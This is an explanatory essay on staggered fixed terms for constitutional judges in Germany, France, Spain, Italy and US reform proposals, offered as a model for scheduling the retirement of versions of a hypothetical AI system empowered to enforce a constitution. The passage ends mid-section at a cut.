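# Staggered fixed terms for constitutional judges as a model for retiring AI guardians on a schedule

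## Constitutional courts, judges' terms and the idea of an AI guardian

A constitutional court is a court that can set aside laws and government acts that conflict with the constitution, a power called constitutional review. Some countries, including Germany and South Korea, have a separate court for this work. In the United States and India, the supreme court does it and also hears ordinary appeals. Judges on many constitutional courts serve one fixed term, and reformers in the United States want eighteen-year Supreme Court terms that expire one at a time.

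If a state ever gave an AI system the power to enforce its constitution, the law could retire each version of that system on the same timetable as human judges and let the elected officials of the day choose the next one.

### Constitutional review

In a typical case, someone affected by a statute goes to court, and the judges compare the statute with the constitution, which takes precedence if the two conflict. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court cannot take up a case on its own initiative, but anyone who believes the state has violated their fundamental rights can complain to it. People brought about 250,000 such complaints between 1951 and 2024, and fewer than two per cent succeeded, according to *Guardian of the Basic Law* (2026), an article on the German information site deutschland.de.

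Success is rare, but the court's reading of the constitution binds everyone. Constitutional phrases are short and general, such as "equal protection of the laws" in the US Constitution, so judges have to work out what they require of a tax rule or a police search. According to the same account, the German court's task is expressly to find modern interpretations, not to keep to the views of the time when the text was drafted. American judges disagree about whether they should do the same, but their reading usually stands because the US Constitution is so hard to amend. *City of Boerne v. Flores* (1997) also limited Congress's power to enforce constitutional rights by statute. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a paper on AI and legal theory, concludes that the Supreme Court has had "effectively sole control over constitutional lawmaking", especially since that decision.

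"Sole" overstates it a little, because presidents and senators decide who sits on the Court. This is why the length of a judge's service matters. Voters cannot dismiss a judge over an unpopular ruling, and they should not be able to, since the court exists partly to protect people from majorities. But a majority chose the judge, and its choice has influence for as long as the judge sits. If a justice joins the US Supreme Court at fifty and leaves at eighty, one president's choice lasts through seven later presidential elections. Shorter service reduces that influence, but it can also make judges timid if they have to please somebody to stay on.

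### How long a judge serves

Countries have settled on four main kinds of tenure.

Federal judges in the United States serve for life unless they resign or Congress removes them by impeachment. Nobody knows in advance when a seat will open, and a justice can time a resignation so that a sympathetic president picks the successor.

India's Supreme Court judges serve until they turn 65. This makes the latest date of each vacancy predictable, but a judge's length of service depends on their age at appointment, so a government can fill a seat for longer by picking a younger judge.

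Judges on South Korea's Constitutional Court serve renewable six-year terms that end on known dates. Renewal is a weakness because it gives a judge who hopes for a second term a reason to please the people who can grant it.

The last kind is the fixed non-renewable term, a set number of years after which the judge leaves and cannot be chosen again. In Germany the term is twelve years, with an age limit of 68. Armenia adopted a twelve-year non-renewable term in its 2015 constitutional amendments, and two judges began such terms in 2018 and 2019, according to a case report on the legal database Lexploria.

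A fixed term sets how long a judge will stay, and staggering spaces the ends of the terms so that seats fall vacant one or a few at a time, on known dates. Suppose a court has three seats, A, B and C, with nine-year terms, in a country that holds an election every three years, shortly before any vacancy. If all three judges start together, they also leave together. To stagger the seats, the country gives the first judge in seat A a three-year term and the first in seat B a six-year term. Every other judge serves the full nine years.

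| Year | Vacancies if all terms end together | Vacancies if terms are staggered |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | A |
| 6 | none | B |
| 9 | A, B and C | C |
| 12 | none | A |
| 15 | none | B |
| 18 | A, B and C | C |

In the middle column, whoever wins the election before year 9 fills the whole court, and the winners of the next two elections fill no seats. In the right-hand column, each election brings one appointment. The appointing majority, meaning the elected officials who can fill a vacancy at the time, gets one seat in three, and a party has to win two elections within nine years before its appointees outnumber the others.

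### The AI guardian

An AI guardian is a hypothetical AI system with legal power to enforce a constitution. A citizen or a group of legislators would challenge a statute before it, as they now do before a court, and its ruling would bind the government.

No state has an AI guardian as of December 2026. Albania has gone furthest in giving an AI system the title of a public office. Its government presented a system called Diella as a virtual minister in 2025, and 39 opposition legislators asked the Constitutional Court to annul parts of the presidential decrees behind the appointment. The court refused on 8 October 2026, according to *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (Albanian Daily News, 2026). It found that the legislators lacked standing and that the provisions had no independent legal effect to review. It also held that the use of AI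 cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers. The decrees therefore stand, but on the court's reasoning any power that goes with the post still belongs to human officials. An Albanian government that wanted an AI guardian would presumably have to amend the constitution first.

In courts, AI advises judges. Abu Dhabi began operating the first phase of a judicial AI platform in September 2026. For certain kinds of criminal case, it recommends a decision and drafts the judgment with citations, but the recommendation does not bind the judge, according to Aletihad's *Abu Dhabi Judiciary Begins Operating the First Phase of the Judicial AI Platform* (2026), a report in Arabic. India's Chief Justice, Surya Kant, made the same distinction in August, saying that AI can assist judicial reasoning but cannot replace judicial conscience, as reported in The New Indian Express' *AI can augment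 reasoning but cannot substitute judicial conscience* (2026). A judge who signs whatever the system drafts would weaken the distinction between advising and deciding in practice, though it would remain in law.

Deciding how long an AI guardian should serve requires knowing what it is. An AI system that can read a statute and write an opinion on it runs on a model, a very large mathematical function. The function turns text into numbers, combines them with billions of other numbers called weights, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The system writes an answer by repeating this step many times. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. Training adjusts them gradually to bring the outputs closer to what the developers want.

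A version is a single trained model with fixed weights. If the developers train it further, the weights change and it becomes a new version, even if the product keeps its name. A version of an AI guardian is the closest equivalent to an individual judge.

Developers also train a model to follow a specification, a written statement of values and rules. In one method, constitutional AI, the model applies a set of written principles to its own outputs, and AI-generated critique and revision replace or supplement the judgments of human labellers. *Living constitutions* (2026) describes this method and, like many developers, calls the document a constitution. The paper draws on political theory and participatory design to propose a way of writing and revising such documents. "Specification" avoids confusion with the constitution of a state. A specification does not settle every case, and two versions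 trained on the same text can answer a hard question differently, much as two judges who swore the same oath can. *Living constitutions* also raises the question of who has custody of the document, which for a guardian would be about as political as the question of who appoints the judges.

Retiring a version means that the operator stops sending it cases. The version's weights are a computer file, which the operator can keep or delete. If the file survives, the version could return to service unchanged in fifty years.

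### Why tenure matters more for software

Even a judge with life tenure leaves office at death, but software has no such limit. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that it would be technically feasible for institutions that run on artificial general intelligence (AGI) to hold to one set of values for millions of years. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

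As part of their case, they survey what has unsettled governments in the past, including foreign intervention, internal rebellion, new technologies, ageing and death. When an authoritarian leader dies, the successor may want something different. In democracies, new generations replace old ones and bring new views. How much political change comes from ageing and death is unclear, and the evidence they give is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would have held power for only four more years if nobody aged.

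Sandberg's figure is less reassuring for courts than it looks, because dictators lose power in many ways, including coups, while judges with life tenure ordinarily face neither coups nor elections. Without death and voluntary departure, there would be very little turnover among these judges.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that AI systems need not die, because they do not age and copies in many places would protect them against accidents and assassins. Copying would also preserve values in far more detail than writing can. We cannot work out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about a moral problem raised by a new technology, because they did not record enough of their views. A stored AI mind could answer such a question. Error correction would keep the stored file from decaying. Its simplest form is to keep several copies and trust the majority. If each copy of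 a given bit has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of damage, the majority of three copies is wrong only if at least two fail, which has a probability of 3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³, or about three in a million. Adding copies reduces this probability exponentially.

Error correction keeps the stored file intact, but it doesn't stop the system's judgment from changing. A system that acts in the world has to learn new facts, and learning could shift its values if they are tangled up with everything else it knows. They propose that an institution could instead store its goal as one or more minds and boot them up from scratch to rule on unclear cases. They call these minds judges, and their example of a question for a judge is what "preserving democracy" means. To keep the ruling from depending on how someone summarised the case, the institution could start many copies, brief each one differently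 and have them discuss the case.

This is nearly an AI guardian, with the longest possible tenure, since the same mind, in its original state, would hear every case. That is hard to reconcile with the German idea that a court should find modern readings of an old text. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recognize that when the world has changed a lot, it is hard to tell which new readings are drift and which are sensible responses to new facts. They answer that it depends on the goal. Human courts have never had to settle this question in general, because new judges keep arriving with the assumptions of their own time.

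The danger here is lock-in, a state in which some feature of society has become very unlikely to change for a very long time. But the three think some things, such as basic human rights, might be worth fixing in place. They also think it plausibly good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting and moral reflection. They add that building such an institution might take some of the same procedures that would lock in more specific values, so its designers would have to take care not to block progress along the way. Giving each version of a guardian a legal term, and having elected officials choose its successor, would be one way to build in an endorsed source of change.

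Their claims are about feasibility, not likelihood, and they only briefly discuss whether anyone would want to build such a thing. They also assume that people can solve the alignment problem, which is getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. They think people probably can, given enough time and investment, partly because a dominant institution could ban rival systems and so use slow and expensive methods. A guardian in an ordinary constitutional state would not have that advantage. They consider the argument about storing information solid and the arguments about alignment and drift less certain.

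The case for terms holds even if an AI guardian would serve for decades rather than millions of years. William O. Douglas, the longest-serving justice in the history of the US Supreme Court, sat for 36 years. A version of an AI guardian that served for sixty would already be something new, and it would need only a stored file, working hardware and a law that never required anyone to replace it.

### The argument for scheduled retirement

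The proposal is to replace a guardian's versions as a staggered court replaces its judges, at dates fixed by law, so that each elected majority has a known share in the institution that can overrule it. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Staggered fixed terms give each electoral period a known number of appointments.
2. A known number of appointments is a known share of influence.
3. That share is worth having in a body whose purpose is to resist majorities.
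4. AI versions can have terms, the majority of the day can choose them, and they lose their influence when they retire.

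## Fixed non-renewable terms in Germany and other European courts

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, the usual example of a court with fixed non-renewable terms, did not start out with them. Under the Act that created it in 1951, judges who came from the federal supreme courts stayed for as long as they held their posts there, in practice until retirement. The others served eight years, and parliament could then re-elect them. A judge with a secure seat could therefore hear a case alongside one who might need votes in parliament within a year or two.

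That arrangement ended on 1 January 1971, when a reform gave judges a single term of twelve years. The reform was meant to strengthen their independence, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's chronology. It also allowed judges to publish dissenting opinions. Three of them did so on 4 January, dissenting from a judgment on wiretapping that the court's Second Senate had delivered in December.

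Non-renewable terms and signed dissents belong together. A signed dissent shows how a judge voted, which is as useful to politicians deciding whether to give that judge another term as it is to lawyers. After 1971 German judges could not be re-elected, so signing a dissent could not hurt their chances of another term.

### How Germany chooses its judges

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has sixteen judges in two senates of eight, and each senate decides cases as the court. The Federal Constitutional Court Act sets out most of the procedure. Candidates must be at least 40, and three judges in each senate must come from the federal supreme courts. The Bundestag, the directly elected chamber of parliament, chooses half of each senate, and the Bundesrat, which represents the governments of the sixteen states, chooses the other half. A judge whose term has ended stays in office until a successor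 takes over, an arrangement called holdover.

Both chambers elect judges by a two-thirds majority. In the Bundestag, a twelve-member committee, with seats in proportion to party strength, must first approve a candidate by at least eight votes. The full chamber then votes by secret ballot and without debate. To win, a candidate needs two-thirds of the votes cast, including the votes of a majority of all members.

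The rule on tied votes affects how much a single appointment is worth. If a senate ties, it cannot find that a law violates the constitution. With all eight judges sitting, five must agree to find a law unconstitutional, so a government that wants to protect its legislation needs only four of them on its side.

The two-thirds requirement means that appointing a judge in Germany takes a wider majority than governing does. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Tasks & organisation* says the requirement keeps the senates balanced. In practice, the parties have agreed which of them proposes a candidate for each seat. When Vice-President Ferdinand Kirchhof's seat came up in 2018, the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) had the right to propose but held only five of the twelve committee seats. According to the article *Patt in Karlsruhe*, they had to find a moderate whom their Social Democratic (SPD) coalition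 partners could support, and they failed to do so before the summer recess. Winning a German election strengthens a party's position in these negotiations but does not entitle it to a set number of judges.

### Moving the rules into the constitution

Until the end of 2024, almost all of these rules were ordinary law. The Basic Law, Germany's constitution, required the two chambers to elect equal numbers of judges, but it did not fix how many judges there were or how long they served. A simple majority could have added a third senate, dropped the two-thirds rule and filled the new seats itself. Karpenstein noted in the German Bar Association's statement on the reform that lawyers had been warning since the 1960s about the power of ordinary legislation over the court.

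Events in Poland and Hungary made the warning more pressing. Sonja Eichwede, the SPD's spokeswoman on legal policy, pointed out in a statement from the party's parliamentary group that attacks on the rule of law in both countries had begun with the constitutional court.

In September 2024 the three parties then in government and the CDU/CSU introduced an amendment to Germany's Basic Law (Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes (Artikel 93 und 94)*, 2024). It added to Article 93 the court's two senates of eight judges each, the twelve-year term, the age limit, the ban on re-election, and the rule that judges stay in office until a successor is appointed. The Bundestag passed the amendment unchanged on 19 December, and the Bundesrat approved it the next day (Bundesrat, *Gesetz zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes (Artikel 93 und 94)*, 2024). Changing any of these rules now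 requires a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

The amendment also made room for a fallback, because a two-thirds rule lets a group with just over a third of the votes stop every election in its chamber. The details are in a companion bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesverfassungsgerichtsgesetzes und des Untersuchungsausschussgesetzes* (2024), and they work like this:

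1. The responsible chamber has two months after a term ends, or after a judge leaves early, to elect a successor.
2. If it fails, the court proposes candidates, three for a single seat. The drafters allowed about a month for this. The chamber can ignore the names.
3. If the chamber still has not elected anyone three months after receiving the proposal, the other chamber may fill the seat as well. Whichever elects first wins.

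The responsible chamber therefore has roughly six months in which only it can fill the seat. If the other chamber then elects a judge, that judge counts as the responsible chamber's choice, so the responsible chamber fills the seat again next time. The responsible chamber also can't stall by failing to ask the court for names, since the court can propose them on its own initiative.

### The disputed election of 2025

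In the summer of 2025, the Bundestag had three seats to fill on the Federal Constitutional Court. Josef Christ's term had ended on 30 November 2024, but he was still serving. Vice-President Doris König's term ended on 30 June 2025, and Ulrich Maidowski had asked to retire early because of ill health. Electing a judge required two-thirds of the votes cast, or 420 if all 630 members voted. The governing CDU/CSU and SPD had 328 seats, and only 413 with the Greens.

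On 7 July, the committee nominated Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf, a law professor and the SPD's choice, for König's seat, as the Bundestag's *Wahl einer Richterin oder eines Richters des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025) shows. Four days later, at the last sitting before the recess, the Bundestag postponed all three elections because too many CDU/CSU members refused to support her. They objected mainly to her position on liberalising abortion law, according to *Germany* (2025), an analysis by the Polish research centre OSW. Reuters' *German parliament appoints three new judges to Constitutional Court* (2025) also describes a right-wing media campaign against her. She withdrew in August, writing that parts of the CDU/CSU had "categorically rejected" her election, DW reported.

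The SPD then put forward Sigrid Emmenegger, a federal administrative judge. On 25 September the Bundestag elected her with 446 votes, Ann-Katrin Kaufhold with 440 and Günter Spinner with 424, according to *Il Bundestag elegge tre nuovi giudici costituzionali* (2025), a briefing by the research service of Italy's Constitutional Court.

Behnke, in *Der Krug geht so lange zum Brunnen, bis er bricht*, blames the failure in July on the erosion of informal norms that coalitions depend on. But a change in the formal rules also mattered. Until 2015 the committee elected the Bundestag's judges itself, and eight votes were enough, as in the 1998 text of the Act in Inter Nationes' *Federal Constitutional Court Act* (1951). Under that rule, the committee vote on 7 July would have made Brosius-Gersdorf a judge. The whole chamber now decides, which makes the election more open but also easier to disrupt.

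Christ stayed on for about ten months after his term ended. Germany held a general election in that time, so the choice of his successor passed from the Bundestag that should have made it to the next one. The court proposed Spinner for the seat in May, so the Bundesrat could probably have elected a successor from August onward, but this fallback did not help.

The two-thirds rule, which gave the CDU/CSU rebels their leverage, is still ordinary law. Maximilian Steinbeis, founder of the legal site Verfassungsblog, had supported the fallback and thought that putting the number of seats and the terms in the Basic Law was an effective guard against court-packing. But in *Stellungnahme zu den Gesetzentwürfen zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes (20/12977) und des Bundesverfassungsgerichtsgesetzes*, he called the absence of the two-thirds rule a serious gap. He was right, because a simple majority could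 still lower the threshold and then fill seats alone as they fell vacant. In October 2026 the federal government saw no need to change how Germany elects these judges, according to the Bundestag's *Keine Änderung bei Verfassungsrichterwahl geplant* (2026).

### Does a single term make judges more independent?

The argument for Germany's single-term rule is that it removes a judge's reason to please whoever grants reappointments. If the term is long, judges also outlast the politicians who chose them, so no single majority controls the court for long.

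Judges on the Court of Justice of the European Union serve six-year terms, and their governments can reappoint them. Hermansen and Naurin collected data on these decisions in *Shaping the bench* and found that reappointment depended on both a judge's ideology and a judge's impact. Judges lost their seats over ideology even though the court votes in secret, which lawyers usually regard as a protection. Governments can evidently learn enough about a judge without seeing the votes, which is a problem for any court that hopes to combine renewable terms with anonymous voting.

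In the same study, judges with more impact were more likely to keep their seats where the court gave out influential positions selectively and openly. This gives some support to renewable terms, because renewal can reward good work as well as loyalty. A court with single terms gives up that reward and must let excellent judges go on the same schedule as poor ones.

Still, a government's preferences threaten independence only if judges respond to them. The best evidence on this comes from the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which has one judge from each member state, who always sits when the court hears a case against that state. Judges used to serve renewable six-year terms. On 1 June 2010, Protocol No. 14, an amendment to the European Convention on Human Rights, replaced these with a single nine-year term.

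A judge who keeps voting for their own country's government may be hoping for renewal, or the government may have picked someone who already agreed with it. In most courts it is very hard to tell which. The reform that ended reappointment in Strasbourg helps separate the two explanations because it also applied to sitting judges. Their governments had chosen them under the old rules, and their opinions presumably did not change overnight, but they could no longer get another term.

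Stiansen (2022), in *(Non)Renewable Terms and Judicial Independence in the European Court of Human Rights*, used the reform to estimate the effect of removing reappointment and found that judges became significantly less inclined to favour the states that had nominated them. Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy (2023), in *Judicial independence and impartiality*, found that judges wrote more opinions after the change, and that more of these criticised the judge's own state while fewer defended it. Judges on single terms were also more likely to treat a violation as a systemic problem and to advise their state on fixing it, which a judge hoping to be nominated again by that state would have reason to avoid.

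This is good evidence that renewable terms distort judging, but the reform lengthened terms as well as making them non-renewable, so some of the effect may come from the extra years of security. Governments also still choose the candidates, so a state can nominate a lawyer who shares its views.

It is more doubtful whether a single term removes every reason to please politicians. In an earlier conference abstract, *Institutional Reform and Judicial Behaviour in the European Court of Human Rights*, Stiansen points out that politicians can reward or punish a judge in other ways, such as through appointment to another attractive post. Kaufhold and Emmenegger were both 49 when the Bundestag elected them, and each will be 61 at the end of a full term, young enough to want another job. This is one source of the final period problem, the risk that office-holders behave differently near the end of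 their terms. German law partly addresses it by letting judges keep a university chair in law, which gives academics a job to return to that no minister controls.

A term limit for judges also doesn't apply to the people who work with them. Dzehtsiarou and Coffey (2014) argue in *Legitimacy and Independence of International Tribunals* that reforms to protect the independence of the Strasbourg court should cover both the judges and the Registry, the staff who support them.

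The claim about long terms is the weakest part of the argument, although the German numbers seem to support it. If sixteen judges served twelve-year terms that ended at even intervals, a little over five (16 × 4/12) would leave during a four-year Bundestag. That is a third of the court, and the remaining judges would date from earlier parliaments.

But this result comes from the even intervals. Without them, long terms can help one party dominate a court, as happened in Hungary. The Fidesz party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, which was enough to rewrite the constitution and elect judges alone. It enlarged the Constitutional Court from eleven judges to fifteen and lengthened the term from nine years to twelve. By 2013 it had chosen most of the judges, and the longer terms gave them more years in office. A long term protects any judge from the next majority, but whether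 it also stops one majority from dominating the court depends on how many seats there are and when they fall vacant.

### A fixed term is not a timetable

German law now fixes the number of seats but does not space the vacancies. Each judge's twelve years begin when that judge takes office, so departures follow the timing of appointments twelve years earlier, including irregularities from late elections and early retirements. The age limit disrupts this pattern further. Christ joined the court in December 2017 and reached the limit of 68 in November 2024, after seven years. König also reached it before her twelve years were up. None of the three vacancies that caused trouble in 2025 came from a judge who had completed a full term.

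As a result, appointments to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court cluster. Wikipedia's *List of justices of the Federal Constitutional Court* shows that two of the Second Senate's sitting judges started in January 2023, two in December 2023 and two in October 2025. Six of the eight seats therefore changed hands in under three years, with none changing in 2024. If the new judges all serve full terms, another cluster will begin in 2035. The two-thirds rule softens the effect because no single party could fill those six seats alone, but the parties that were strong in parliament at the time still had far more seats to bargain over than those before or after them.

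France has a real timetable. Under Article 56 of its constitution, the Constitutional Council has nine appointed members with non-renewable nine-year terms, and a third of them leave every three years. Each time, the President of the Republic names one new member, the president of the National Assembly names another and the president of the Senate names the third. If a member dies or resigns, the replacement serves out the remainder of the term, so an early departure does not shift the dates. (The article also makes former presidents members for life, an odd exception to an otherwise strict schedule.)

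Even so, French presidents do not get equal numbers of appointments, because they serve five-year terms and renewals come every three years. Emmanuel Macron named one member in 2019 and another in 2022 during his first term, but his second term, from 2022 to 2027, includes only the 2025 renewal. A regular timetable makes the number of appointments predictable, but presidents get equal numbers only if the timetable fits the electoral calendar.

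Spain has the same nine-year terms, with renewals every three years, under Article 159 of its constitution, but it divides the seats differently. Congress and the Senate each choose four of the Constitutional Court's twelve judges, and the government and the General Council of the Judiciary, which governs Spanish judges, each choose two. Congress fills its four seats at one renewal, the Senate fills its four at another, and the government and the Council fill theirs at a third.

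Each appointing body's regular turn to choose judges comes once every nine years. Spaniards elect a new Congress at least every four years, so some Congresses choose four constitutional judges and others choose none. The court's seats are staggered, but not in a way that gives voters a say through every Congress they elect.

### When nobody chooses a successor

A timetable also depends on politicians choosing successors on time, which they often fail to do when an appointment needs a supermajority. European constitutions handle these delays differently.

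| Court | Term | When seats fall vacant | If nobody has chosen a successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 12 years, with an age limit of 68 | One by one, as each judge's service ends | The judge stays, and the successor gets a full term |
| Spain | 9 years | Four seats every three years | The judge stays, and the delay comes off the successor's term |
| Italy | 9 years | One by one, nine years after each judge's oath | The seat is empty, and the successor gets a full term |

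Italy applies its fixed term strictly, and Article 135 of its constitution provides that a judge leaves office and stops work when the nine years are over. The President of the Republic, Parliament and the country's highest courts each choose five of the fifteen judges, and Parliament needs a supermajority. Three judges left together on 11 November 2023. The President had chosen two of them and replaced both within days. Parliament had chosen the third, the court's president, Silvana Sciarra, and took fifteen months to fill her seat.

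Three more of the judges elected by Parliament left in December 2024, leaving the court with eleven. Italian law requires at least eleven judges for a valid sitting, so a single illness could have stopped its work. Parliament elected four judges on 13 February 2025. Sciarra's seat had been empty for fifteen months, which suggests that a vacancy alone puts little pressure on politicians to act. They reached a deal only when the whole court was at risk. According to Amato, a legal scholar who has studied the ban on holdover, scholars take up the subject during each delay and drop it once the seats are full, so the main problems remain unsolved.

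Article 17 of the Organic Law on Spain's Constitutional Court keeps judges in office until their successors arrive, as German law does. This holdover rule avoids paralysis but rewards delay, because a party that likes the outgoing judge can keep that judge by refusing to agree on anybody else.

Holdover became a serious problem in Spain in 2022. The terms of the four judges whom the government and the Council had chosen ended on 12 June, but the Council could not agree on its two replacements. In December the governing parties tried to break the deadlock with amendments that would have changed the appointment procedure. On 19 December the court voted six to five to suspend the parliamentary vote on those amendments. Four of the eleven judges who voted were in holdover, so they were in effect deciding whether parliament could make it easier to replace them. New judges took over in January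 2023.

Those new judges will serve less than nine years because, since 2010, Article 16 of the same law has deducted any delay in a renewal from the successors' terms. Their terms will end in June 2031, as they would have if the judges had started on time. German law has no such rule, so every delay in filling a seat pushes back all its later renewals. Spinner's twelve-year term began in October 2025, so Christ's old seat is next due in the autumn of 2037, about ten months later than if the election had been prompt.

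Spain's rule, which deducts any delay in filling a seat from the new judge's term, looks better than Germany's for anyone who wants predictable vacancies, but it penalizes the side whose appointment was delayed. Suppose a seat is due to pass from a judge whom party A likes to one whom party B likes, and A blocks the election for a year. In Germany, A gains a year of the old judge, and B's choice still serves for twelve years. In Spain, A gains the same year, but B's choice serves for eight years instead of nine. A law that set terms for versions of an AI guardian would have to choose between these two rules.

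## Staggering and the American proposals for eighteen-year terms

The number of US Supreme Court justices a president appoints depends largely on luck. Jimmy Carter appointed none in his four years, while Donald Trump appointed three in his first four. Reformers want a schedule that gives every presidential term two appointments. Their detailed proposals are meant to make the argument's first premise true, that staggered terms give each electoral period a known number of appointments. They also have to deal with the problems that have troubled the European courts, especially early departures and politicians who won't choose a successor.

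### Why eighteen years

The Supreme Court has nine seats. If one falls vacant every two years, replacing all nine justices takes eighteen years, so each justice serves eighteen years. Each four-year presidential term includes two vacancies.

If a court has *n* seats and each justice serves *T* years, a four-year presidential term brings 4*n*/*T* vacancies on average. Presidents can get equal numbers of appointments only if this average is a whole number. In *Designing Supreme Court Term Limits*, Chilton, Epps and colleagues list the main options for a nine-member court as terms of 9, 12, 18 or 36 years, which bring four, three, two or one appointments per presidential term.

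| Seats | Length of term | Time between vacancies | Vacancies in a presidential term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 18 years | 24 months | 2 |
| 9 | 12 years | 16 months | 3 |
| 9 | 15 years | 20 months | 2 or 3 |
| 8 | 18 years | 27 months | 1 or 2 |
| 10 | 18 years | 21.6 months | 2 or 3 |

An eight-member court would need sixteen-year terms to keep two appointments per presidential term, and a ten-member court would need twenty-year terms.

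Twelve-year terms, which the conservative commentator Mark Levin has proposed, would also spread nine seats evenly across presidential terms. But a two-term president would then choose six of the nine justices, compared with four under eighteen-year terms. Eighteen years is the shortest term that treats all presidential terms equally and still denies a two-term president a majority, though a party that wins three elections in a row would still get six seats. Judge Laurence Silberman suggested the shortest term, five years, which would let every two-term president replace the whole Court.

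The eighteen-year timetable depends on the Court having nine seats, but the US Constitution does not fix the number. Congress has changed it six times, to between five and ten, according to Chacha, Bannon and Spaulding (2026), in *Constitutional Analysis of Proposals for Statutory Supreme Court Term Limits*, a memorandum from the Brennan Center for Justice. Some Democrats now want thirteen justices, which would require terms of twenty-six years to give each presidential term two appointments, or thirteen years to give it four. In September 2026, House Republicans were considering a constitutional amendment to cap the Court at nine, as News From The States' *9 justices on the Supreme Court or 13?* (2026) reported. An amendment that fixed the number would also protect the timetable, much as Germany's did when it wrote the size of its court into the Basic Law.

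### Four early plans

According to Chilton and colleagues, Philip Oliver was the first scholar to set out the scheme, in a 1986 article that included a draft constitutional amendment. One seat would open in each odd-numbered year. The amendment would have covered sitting justices, but only after a delay of about five years. If a justice left early, a replacement would serve out the rest of the term and could not then serve a full one, a restriction close to the French rule.

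James DiTullio and John Schochet, two law students at the University of Virginia, revived the idea in 2004. Their amendment also covered sitting justices and would usually have applied to them sooner. They disagreed with Oliver about how to fill a vacancy that opens shortly before the seat's term ends. If a justice died in the second year of a presidential term, with one year left in the seat's term, Oliver would let the president appoint one person for nineteen years. DiTullio and Schochet would have the president appoint one person for the remaining year and then another for the full eighteen. The second appointment would come after the midterm elections, in which the president's party often loses Senate seats, so the seat might go to a more moderate judge or stay empty.

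Steven Calabresi and James Lindgren (2006), both law professors at Northwestern University, thought it unfair and unnecessary to apply the limit to sitting justices. Under their amendment, those justices would keep life tenure, and each new justice would take the next open place in a sequence of eighteen-year terms, whose dates would stay fixed no matter when the sitting justices left. If the sequence had a term starting in 2023 and a justice retired in 2022, the successor would serve nineteen years, until 2041. If another justice retired in 2023, that successor would take the term starting in 2025.

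Roger Cramton and Paul Carrington tried to create eighteen-year terms without a constitutional amendment. Their draft statute would add a justice every odd-numbered year and let only the nine most junior hear ordinary cases. After eighteen years, a justice would have nine newer colleagues and would stop hearing those cases, but would stay on the Court for life, keeping the title and doing other judicial work. Sitting justices were exempt, and the regular appointments would begin only after the last of them had left. Most statutory proposals since then have used some version of this design.

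### Sitting justices

Chilton and colleagues identify nine questions that a complete plan must answer: how long terms last, when in a presidential term appointments fall, when the new system starts, what happens to sitting justices, who fills a seat that opens early, what justices do after their terms, what happens if the Senate refuses to vote, who becomes chief justice, and whether to proceed by statute or amendment.

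Most plans put the appointments in the first and third years of a presidential term, so that none falls in a presidential election year. The office of chief justice is harder to schedule because it belongs to a single seat, which on an eighteen-year cycle would become vacant in only one presidential term out of every four or five. A plan could avoid this by giving the post to the longest-serving active justice or letting the justices elect a chief.

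Sitting justices are a harder problem. A plan that covers them can start spacing vacancies almost at once, but it changes the conditions of a job they accepted for life, so it looks like an attack on particular people and invites a lawsuit. Exempting them avoids this but means waiting for them to leave. Chilton and colleagues estimate that the transition would take an average of fifty-two years under plans that wait and sixteen under plans that begin at once.

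Two proposals would start regular appointments without limiting the terms of sitting justices, and each has an odd result. A bill that Representative Ro Khanna introduced in 2020 would have let the Court grow during the transition, in theory to eighteen active justices. The advocacy group Fix the Court once proposed that new justices wait to join the bench until they were among the nine most senior, so an early appointee could have spent a good part of an eighteen-year term waiting.

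Postponing the start also has a political drawback. Adrian Vermeule, a legal scholar whom Chilton and colleagues cite, describes a trade-off between impartiality and motivation. A reform that begins years from now looks fair because nobody knows whom it will help, but for the same reason nobody has much reason to push for it.

### Early departures and senior justices

Justices will sometimes die or resign before their eighteen years are up, and the rule for replacing them affects how many appointments a president gets. Suppose a justice whose term runs from 2029 to 2047 dies in 2037.

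Under Oliver's rule, the president in office appoints someone for the remaining ten years. That president has three appointments instead of two, but the seat still opens in 2047. Cramton and Carrington would let the president make an extra appointment to replace the next scheduled one, even if a later president was due to make it. A justice could then resign early to give a friendly president a full eighteen-year appointment, which brings back the strategic retirement that term limits are supposed to end. Under Oliver's rule, the same justice could give that president only the rest of the term to fill.

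A third way is to recall a justice whose term has finished, so that no president gains an appointment. The recalled justice's votes still count, so the president who chose that justice gains some extra influence. Chilton and colleagues suggest giving priority to a senior justice chosen by the president whose appointees have served the least time on the Court.

For plans that cover sitting justices, they also propose rearranging the order of departure when one leaves early. Suppose Justice Brett Kavanaugh is due to leave in 2036 and Justice Amy Coney Barrett in 2038, and Barrett resigns in 2030. If the president has not yet made two appointments that term, Barrett's successor gets a full eighteen years and Kavanaugh moves to her 2038 date. Their other, more inventive idea is for a president to name backups along with each justice, perhaps with the Senate confirming them all at once. If the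 justice died, a backup chosen by the same president would finish the term. This comes closest to giving each president a fixed share of appointments, although they think it would almost certainly need a constitutional amendment.

Recall requires senior justices, and statutory plans need them anyway because a statute cannot remove a justice from office. In most such plans, a senior justice can sit on lower courts and stand in on the Supreme Court. Rosenbaum (2026), in *Four Recusals, No Quorum*, points out that senior justices could also replace active justices who have to withdraw from a case. Nobody can do this at present, and because the Court needs six justices to hear a case, four withdrawals are enough to stop it.

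Keeping retired justices on the bench also reduces the final period problem, since a justice with a salary and judicial work for life has less need to please a future employer. Chilton and colleagues would also ban some later jobs, such as work for law firms with business before the Court. They doubt many justices would be tempted, but a ban would have little downside.

### If the Senate will not vote

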